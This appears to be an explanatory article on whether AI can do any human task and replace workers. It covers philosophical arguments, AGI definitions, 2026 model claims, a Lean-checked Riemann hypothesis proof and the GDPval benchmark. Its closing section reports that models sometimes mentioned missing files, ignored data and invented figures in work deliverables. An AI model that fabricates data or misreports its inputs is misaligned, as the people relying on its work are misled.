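# Can AI do any task a human can, and what would make it reliable enough to replace a worker?

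## What it means for a machine to do any task a human can

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them. For most of the field's history, each AI system did one thing, such as playing chess or sorting mail. Large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, now do such varied work that researchers and companies ask whether a machine could do everything a person can. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks, though authors disagree about how wide the range must be and what counts as matching.

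The question "can AI do any task a human can?" combines three questions: whether a machine could in principle do every human task, however long it took to build; whether today's systems can do those tasks even once; and whether they can do them reliably enough to work unsupervised. People often argue past each other because they are answering different ones. For example, a philosopher may correctly argue that nothing rules out a machine that does all of an accountant's work, but that doesn't mean a finance director should trust current systems with the accounts.

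### Tasks and jobs

A task is one piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as translating a letter, reconciling two ledgers, or finding the fault in a pump. A job is a changing set of tasks, plus responsibility for them.

A clerk who pays a company's suppliers matches invoices to orders, enters amounts and schedules payments. One could test a machine on each of these tasks separately, but the tasks keep changing, for example when new tax rules come in or the company buys a rival and inherits its bookkeeping. The clerk also has to recognize when there is a task to do, such as when a supplier's "new bank details" come from an odd email address. If €40,000 goes to the wrong account, everyone in the office knows that she has to explain the mistake and get the money back.

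A machine could pass a test on every task in a worker's job description and still be unable to replace that worker. "Can do any task" is a weaker claim than "can do any job", so evidence for the first does not automatically support the second.

### The argument in principle

The argument that a machine could, in principle, do any task a human can is that people do these tasks with brains and bodies, which are physical systems. At least one arrangement of matter can therefore do them all, and nobody has yet identified a human task that needs a process no machine could carry out.

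A more precise version of the question is whether a computer could do any task a human can. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, treats AI as an inquiry into whether cognition is computable, meaning whether some step-by-step procedure could produce it. Showing that something is not computable takes a mathematical proof. Alan Turing gave one for the halting problem in 1936, when he proved that no single program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Specialists have not accepted any comparable proof about cognition, and Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical reason why AI must fail. He grants that cognition might still turn out not to be computable. He also points out that cognition is an informal notion, and that mathematicians cannot prove theorems about it until somebody formalises it. The absence of a proof is therefore weaker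 evidence that AI can succeed than it first appears.

Because brains are physical, some physical device can do human work, but it doesn't follow that a digital computer can, or that anyone could afford one that did. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold that the brain is a kind of complex system that nobody can model accurately enough for engineering. Rapaport answers that a machine need not copy human cognition to do what human cognition does. Consciousness is the other common objection. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden saw no obstacle in principle to human-level AI, except possibly consciousness. But consciousness matters less for tasks than one might expect, since a reader can judge a translation without knowing whether the translator felt anything.

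Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" addresses a looser kind of doubt under the heading "arguments from various disabilities". These arguments take the form "a machine will never do X", where X might be having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream or doing something really new. Turing observed that people seldom support such claims, and thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, served one narrow purpose and were useless for anything slightly different. He attributed many of those limits to the machines' very small memories. He also answered some of the claims individually. For example, he argued that people who say machines cannot make mistakes are confusing mechanical faults with wrong conclusions. A machine that generalises from evidence will sometimes reach wrong conclusions,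 as language models do.

Turing's reply is a good defence against inferring the limits of all machines from the limits of old ones. It does not show that a machine could do any particular X, and the same caution applies to extrapolating from a run of impressive machines to every task.

### Know-how, Gödel's theorem and the cost of learning

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the programs of the time, which worked from facts and rules that programmers had written out. He argued that skilled people mostly do not work that way. An experienced driver sees what a situation calls for without consulting a rule, and her sense of what is relevant comes from having a body, a history and things she cares about. If programmers write the rules down anyway, they need further rules for when to apply them, and those rules need further rules in turn, without end.

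Dreyfus's argument has held up very well as a diagnosis of 1970s AI. It is flawed as an argument about machines in general, because nobody needs to formalise know-how that a machine can learn from examples. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, learn this way, and can recognise faces without an engineer writing down the rules. By the 1992 edition, Dreyfus took neural networks more seriously, but worried that a network without human needs and a human body would generalise from its examples in ways that people find inappropriate. This seems a better objection, but it is no longer an objection in principle, because testing can show how often a system generalises badly and on which tasks.

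The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic contains a sentence that the system can neither prove nor refute. Roughly, this sentence, G, amounts to "G is unprovable". If G were false, the system could prove it, but a sound system proves only truths. So G is true, and the system cannot prove it. Lucas argued that every computer is an instance of some formal system and therefore has a G that it can never produce as true, while we can see that G is true.

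The standard reply, as Rapaport sets it out, disputes the claim that "we can see" that G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. It is hard to believe that anyone could check this from outside for a program complicated enough to match a human mind. A second computer could also prove the first one's G. Turing remarked in 1951 that mathematicians' power to find entirely new methods comes with a tendency to make mistakes, and a mind that makes mistakes cannot claim the consistency on which the argument depends. Even if Lucas were right, the task he reserves for humans is a very odd one that employers do not hire people to do.

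The most recent mathematical objection, and the most relevant to engineers, comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). The paper accepts for the sake of argument that cognition is a form of computation, which Lucas denied, but disputes the step from "possible in principle" to "feasible in practice".

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with perfect data and access to every learning method that exists or ever will. She draws examples from a distribution D of situations and the behaviours that people show in them. From these she has to find a program A, no larger than her memory allows, that with some non-negligible probability meets this condition:

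Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n measures how complex the situations are. The fraction on the right is the score for blind guessing, which is 0.2 if two of ten possible behaviours are human-like. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations grow more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. This is a very weak requirement, since Dr Ingenia only has to do slightly better than guessing, some of the time.

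Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for her problem would also solve another, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, one receives samples and must determine which of two things is true: either a small, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly, or no small program does appreciably better than guessing. Someone with a fast learning method could train on the samples and test whether the result beat chance on fresh ones. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no fast learning method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that learning human-level cognition from data would take astronomical resources at realistic levels of complexity, and that whatever engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy".

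Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof first defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but later treats it as any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of those distributions are hopeless to learn, such as one generated with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards. Human behaviour has far more structure. The proof therefore establishes only that some distributions defeat every fast learning method, which theorists had known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof runs exactly as before, yet neural networks learned to label ImageNet more than a decade ago. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that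 no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

This seems to defeat the theorem as a result about AGI, but Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour can be learned with feasible resources, and nobody has proved it. The general warning that something possible in principle may never be feasible in practice still stands. The theorem is also about behaving as people do, which is not quite the same as getting work done. A program can reconcile two ledgers by a method no person would use.

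### Tasks that are human by definition

Machines cannot do some tasks, no matter how capable they become. A witness in court reports under oath what she saw or heard. The court wants her because she was there, lawyers can question her, and the court can punish her for lying. A camera may record a collision much better than a witness remembers it, and the court may well admit the recording as evidence, but the recording is not testimony. Voting, serving on a jury and consenting to one's own surgery are also tasks of this kind.

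Machines are excluded from these tasks by rules about who must do them. Legislators could change some of these rules, but better engineering will not. A claim that AI can do "any" task can reasonably leave such tasks out, as long as whoever makes the claim says so. The tasks still matter when the claim is about jobs, because many ordinary jobs include one or two of them. For example, software might find every crack in a wall, but the law may still require a building inspector to sign the certificate and answer for the building.

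### How the answer changes with the definition of AGI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" is stricter than "match", but "most" is lenient, since a system could lose to people at 49% of paid work and still qualify. Unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children, does not count. The wording does not exclude physical work. However, in *Position* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine definitions of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. OpenAI has also used a vaguer definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. The principles that its chief executive Sam Altman published in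 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says the machine must be able to do any cognitive task that people can do. This excludes physical work, but it demands far more than doing most cognitive tasks. His colleague Shane Legg's older definition covers the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. It is easier to meet, but Morris and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

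The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a system beats professionals at most office work but cannot learn an unfamiliar card game by watching a few rounds. It is AGI under a reading of OpenAI's charter that ignores physical work, but not under Hassabis's definition. A system with every human mental ability but no hands would be AGI under Hassabis's definition. It might not be under a strict reading of the charter, because so much paid work consists of lifting, cooking, nursing and building.

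Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of claims about AI, requires in his definition that an AGI be about as resourceful and reliable as people. One of his five proposed tests, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, also requires a body. At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could take on an open-ended range of tasks. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article about OpenAI's latest claims, describes how the word's meaning has shifted. Many people now use "AGI" to mean something superhuman, but breadth and level of ability are separate: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

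Morris and colleagues had based their "Levels of AGI" on that same separation. It classifies systems by breadth, either narrow or general, and by performance, mostly measured against adults who have the skill in question. A system's English prose, for example, is compared with that of fluent writers rather than that of all people.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
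|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

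To be rated general, a system must reach that performance on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues also require it to be able to learn new skills and recognize when to ask for help. Physical ability adds to its generality but is not required. The last column is three years old, and its models are long obsolete. The scale has aged better, though its makers acknowledge that they do not list the tasks or set the share a system must pass, which they guess is very high but below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade breadth on their own five-step scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that "narrow or general" is too crude a choice.

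The choice of people matters as much as the choice of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, proposes testing systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That comparison is sensible for attention or memory, but it would be too lenient for paid work. The median adult cannot draft a contract, so a client who needs one would rather hire the median lawyer.

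### Booking a trip, and what 95% is worth

Suppose someone asks an AI to book a trip to Lisbon, leaving on Tuesday and returning on Friday, for under €400, with a hotel near the conference. A language model on its own can only write about the trip. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools to take actions, step by step, towards a goal. It searches for flights, reads and compares the results, fills in the form and pays. The *scaffold*, which some authors call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In this example, it includes the browser the model controls, the file with the traveller's passport number, and perhaps a rule to ask before spending money. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people will use. They concede that the same model then looks more intelligent in a better scaffold, as a person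 would with a calculator.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, a benchmark might contain 200 travel requests, with the rule that a booking counts only if the dates, price and hotel all fit the request. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that meet the scoring rule, so an agent that gets 190 of the 200 bookings right has a success rate of 95%.

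That 95% doesn't show whether the agent would fail on the same ten requests tomorrow. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated attempts at one task can produce very different results, especially when the task has many steps. A hotel slightly too far away lowers the figure as much as a non-refundable flight in the wrong month. The figure also leaves out speed, though an agent that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. It also matters whether the 95% applies to the whole trip or to each step. If a booking takes five steps, each goes right 95% of the time independently of the others, and the agent never catches its own errors, then only about 77% of trips come out right. *Reliability* is the broader notion of how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are.

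Whether a 95% success rate is good enough depends on the consequences of the other 5%. A manager who asks for twenty draft e-mails and gets nineteen good ones has an excellent assistant, because she was going to read them all before sending them and loses only a minute on the bad one. A system that makes 10,000 payments a day with the same success rate gets 500 wrong every day. Some of the money is never recovered, and because nobody knows which payments are wrong, the staff have to check all 10,000.

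The payment system would be far more useful at the same 95% if it could identify its doubtful cases and pass them to a person. This is one reason Morris and colleagues treat knowing when to ask for help as a requirement for generality and keep a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from AI as a tool to AI that acts entirely alone. A more capable system makes more autonomy possible, but somebody still has to decide how much to allow. Burnell and colleagues write that anyone about to deploy a system has to test it on the actual work, and they do not offer their ten faculties as a basis for deciding how much autonomy to allow.

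## The 2026 claims that general AI has arrived

OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told an interviewer that people might look back on this period as the time when someone created AGI, perhaps with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived." Both men have products to sell, which doesn't make them wrong. The bigger problem is that neither man defined AGI or gave a test or threshold for it, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

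Without a definition of general AI, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claims that it has arrived. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, Brockman would have to show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under Hassabis's definition, one cognitive task that people can do and Astra can't would refute Brockman's claim. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already concluded in 2023 that general AI had arrived.

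### Astra's results

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gives its own results for dozens of benchmarks. Six of them roughly show the range.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Astra | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 90.2% (Claude Fable 5) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer through its screen | 72.6% (partial credit) | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
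| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out professional tasks on a computer | 59.3% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Program and run software by typing commands | 57.9% | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| AutomationBench | Complete business workflows | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

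The scores in the third column don't show that Astra is more than twice as good at mathematics as at office work, because one benchmark may contain harder tasks than another, and OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison. The company also reports the best result from the model's various reasoning settings, which is a reasonable way to show what the model can do but overstates the performance a customer will usually get.

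Astra's OSWorld score of 72.6% allows partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the share of tasks it completed must be lower unless it earned either full credit or none on each one. Half-finished work is sometimes worth half as much as finished work, but it can also leave things worse than if the work had never been started. A customer database with half its addresses updated is worse than one that is consistently out of date, because nobody knows which half to trust.

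One result in OpenAI's table also weakens the claim that Astra in particular reached AGI. On a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2, while three of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 62.1 and 65.7. If Astra is AGI, then by this measure those three models are too, but they didn't attract the same attention.

### ARC-AGI-3

The most interesting evidence for Brockman and Huang's claims comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that studies how efficiently AI systems learn new skills. The games have no written instructions. The player sees a simple scene, has a few possible actions, and must experiment to work out what each action does, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions the player uses compared with people, so an agent that finds the answer after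 thousands of random moves scores very low. Because the games are unfamiliar, training on most of the internet doesn't help much.

ARC Prize tested Astra on launch day with two scaffolds, which are programs that send the model a series of requests as it plays a game. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, which treats every company's models the same way, and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's system. The adapted scaffold preserves Astra's reasoning from one request to the next, while the standard one loses some of it.

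Both numbers are legitimate. The 62.7% is better for comparing models, and OpenAI exaggerates its lead by printing only the 99.9% next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. But the 99.9% is probably closer to what Astra can do in practice, since nobody who wanted work done would choose software that discards the model's reasoning. OpenAI says it changed two settings to match real use and did not tailor them to this benchmark. With the adapted scaffold, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described as effectively human parity on the test.

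ARC Prize nevertheless warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, which seems right. The foundation built the games to measure progress in one ability, learning new skills efficiently. Each game has fixed rules and an unambiguous way to win, and the only penalty for experimenting is a lower score. A new accounts clerk also has to learn without a complete manual, but her colleagues break the rules, many of her goals are unwritten, and an experiment with the payment system can cost €40,000.

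### The case that general AI is already here

The best argument that general AI is already here predates Astra. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that people hold machines to a standard no human meets. Nobody denies that a physicist has general intelligence because she makes mistakes or can't also write good poetry in Hungarian, so general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every subject. In their view, it requires enough breadth and depth, which language models have, but doesn't require thinking the way humans do.

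In an interview with Musser, Agüera y Arcas suggests how this could have happened. Language models train on a single task, predicting the next word, just as a chess program trains on chess. But predicting words well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, so he calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else. He concedes that people are different. Someone with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas a language model has no clean separation between language and those abilities.

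Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser also interviewed, isn't persuaded. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading, and would answer simple questions without huge amounts of computing power. This is a fair criticism of the systems' efficiency, but an odd reason to deny that they are general. Most people would call a machine general if it could do all human work, even if it was expensive and had read everything. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

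Chen and his co-authors seem right that a general intelligence may have gaps. Their argument helps less with the question of replacing a worker, because that depends on whether the gaps affect the job. The physicist's bad poetry doesn't matter to her employer, who hired her for physics, but an agent that completes 41% of business workflows has gaps in the work it would be hired to do.

### Tests that a general AI might have to pass

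Since no generally accepted test of AGI exists, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. Other tests cover abilities that nobody had directly tested in Astra. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which a language model without a body can't attempt. Nils Nilsson's employment test, which is much more relevant to replacing workers, would measure a machine by the share of paid human jobs it could do acceptably. Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived is responsible for supplying the missing results, although their absence doesn't mean that Astra failed.

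Marcus answered Huang with a more specific list. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had drawn up ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027, with eight successes as the bar. The tasks fall into rough groups:

- following the plot of a new film, and of a new novel, well enough to answer questions about the characters' motives
- learning a new video game within minutes or hours
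- writing accurate short biographies, and legal briefs that cite no invented cases
- writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't a programmer
- turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
- producing a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay and a Nobel-quality discovery, with little or no human help

ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence on the video game, though its games are much simpler than commercial ones. Literary work looks further off. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in his newsletter thezvi, wrote in late November that AIs remained remarkably bad at writing. However, some users he quoted praised the prose of Gemini Neon, Google's newest model.

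Chen and his co-authors would surely object that the list is unfair, because hardly any human could win a Pulitzer, let alone an Oscar and a Nobel as well. Skilled people can do the other seven tasks. Any competent lawyer, for example, can write a brief without making up cases. But a system that did all seven would still need to produce work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel to reach eight. On balance, the bar is too high for testing whether AI is as general as one person, but about right for comparing it with people collectively.

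*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures abilities rather than feats, and takes its list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' standard account of how human mental abilities divide up. The ten abilities are worth ten points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

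The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 overall and still behave like someone with amnesia. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so we can't infer Astra's total from GPT-5's 57, and the ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that on-the-spot reasoning in particular has improved a great deal.

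Memory is harder to judge. OpenAI describes an experimental feature of Codex, its programming tool, that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier messages when a session outgrows the amount of text it can consider at once. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a "contortion", the use of one ability to make up for the lack of another. People keep notes too, and notes are enough for many tasks, but a worker who had to reread them every morning to find out what her job was would not be getting better at it.

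### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers s except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

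Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, instead of an ordinary paper. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. The kernel is conventional software that applies fixed rules, not a language model, so the check does not depend on one AI approving another's work.

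A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis can still mislead if the checker has a bug or the code proves a different statement. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, addressed both risks in a joint statement on 21 November, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that its theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

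The theorem's wording is also reassuring because nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier. Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic released a paper in which Claude claims to separate two classes of algebraic problems known as VP and VNP. In that case, however, the paper acknowledges that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the informal claims, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

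The Russian outlet iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some extra checks on the Riemann proof were still running on 22 November, including a repeat run of the whole proof through Lean's official kernel. The completed checks had found no errors. The library also proves a generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider classes that mathematicians care about. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT independently checked the short version and found no errors.

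It would take a remarkable coincidence of bugs for the proof to be wrong, but James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, said that no human yet fully understood it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's explanation for human readers, written with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages and was incomplete. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, accepts that the proof has passed formal verification, but says that the prize rules also require broad acceptance based on understanding, and that the institute will not hurry.

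### What Alpöge contributed

The starting point was a human proof. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove an analogous statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeated roots as many times as they repeat. To show that an equation has few solutions, one constructs a polynomial that has every solution as a root repeated m times. If there are N solutions, then N × m ≤ d, so N is at most d/m, and a larger m gives a tighter bound. Repeated roots can be detected by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers can't be differentiated, which makes the method difficult to apply to them.

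Alpöge chose the problem, thought two ideas from a toy version of it might combine, and steered the work towards a setting where they could. There he and Claude tried to replace repeated roots with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. By his account, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand links for a sum up to a million. He says that dozens of such moments followed and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he also admits he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

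Everything known about this division of labour comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude and made his announcement in the week the company went public. The checkers confirm the theorem, but not who thought of what. Even so, he has more reason to claim credit for himself than to give it to Claude. The fairest description seems to be that a specialist directed the work over about six weeks and an internal version of Claude supplied much of the mathematics, including parts that he could not have done. Claude therefore did far more than routine calculation, but it did not work unsupervised.

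### Uneven capability

Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, one of the most admired living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, calls the proof the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

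Difficulty for people is evidently a poor guide to difficulty for machines, since office work has still not been fully automated. Researchers call a system's capability *uneven*, or "jagged", when it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find easy. Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The evidence for such weaknesses is thinner than the evidence for the mathematical ability, because no one has tested the internal Claude on planning a wedding. The AGI Society's warning against adding up the feats of different systems applies here too, but the released Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 31.4% on AutomationBench. A more intelligent model is also not always more useful, at least in the opinion of one experienced user. Mowshowitz, again in thezvi, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra,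 which OpenAI released in November, was smarter than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things.

In mathematics, unlike most work, the proof checker Lean can determine with certainty whether an answer is right. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and the checker will identify any correct answer. A very unreliable model combined with a perfect checker therefore makes a very reliable system. Without the checker, the same model would still produce about five right answers in 5,000 attempts, but there would be no indication of which they were.

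The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He means this as a warning, because he counts improving AI as testable. By the same reasoning, progress may be slower on work that is hard to test. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, a physicist on OpenAI's reasoning team posted an 83-page paper, written with Astra's help, that proposes a quantum theory of gravity. No program can check whether the theory describes the universe, and VentureBeat reports that physicists are still arguing about it.

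## Paid professional work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Most paid work can't be checked automatically, the way Lean checks a proof. A client or manager decides whether the finished report, drawing or video is good enough, so anyone who tests AI on paid work needs people to judge the results. Two research teams did this on a large scale in 2025, and their results look contradictory. On GDPval, which tests mostly office work, OpenAI's model GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons with experienced professionals. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which tests freelance projects, the same model did acceptable work 1.7% of the time.

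### How GDPval works

OpenAI built GDPval to measure what models can do at work before the effects reach economic statistics, which may take decades. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, OpenAI chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages.

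Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a *deliverable*, the finished piece of work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises a few of them. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to look up World Health Organization standards and follow them in preparing an Excel quote from a price list. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field investigators' reports into a single report on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

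To score a model, OpenAI shows another expert in the same occupation the request and unlabeled deliverables from the model and the professional. The expert ranks the deliverables, which takes over an hour on average. For the first results, each model attempted 220 of the tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

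Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists two measures for GDPval: the share of comparisons the model wins, and the share it wins or ties. The second is more useful for judging whether a model could do the work, because the model's quote only needs to be as good as the account manager's.

Of the seven models in OpenAI's original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, the top score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%. Experts thus judged its work on well-defined office tasks to be at least as good as a professional's about three times in four.

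OpenAI has since made an internal successor, GDPval v2, from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, while producing 22% less text. That is a respectable gain for about ten weeks, but an employer can't tell from it how often the work is good enough. The gain also can't be added to the 74%, because the tasks are different.

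### How the models failed

When experts preferred the professional's deliverable in the 2025 tests, it was most often because the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. This was the main problem for Claude, Gemini and Grok. Replies from Gemini and Grok often mentioned files that were missing, or ignored the data in the reference files. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly on formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or got a calculation wrong.

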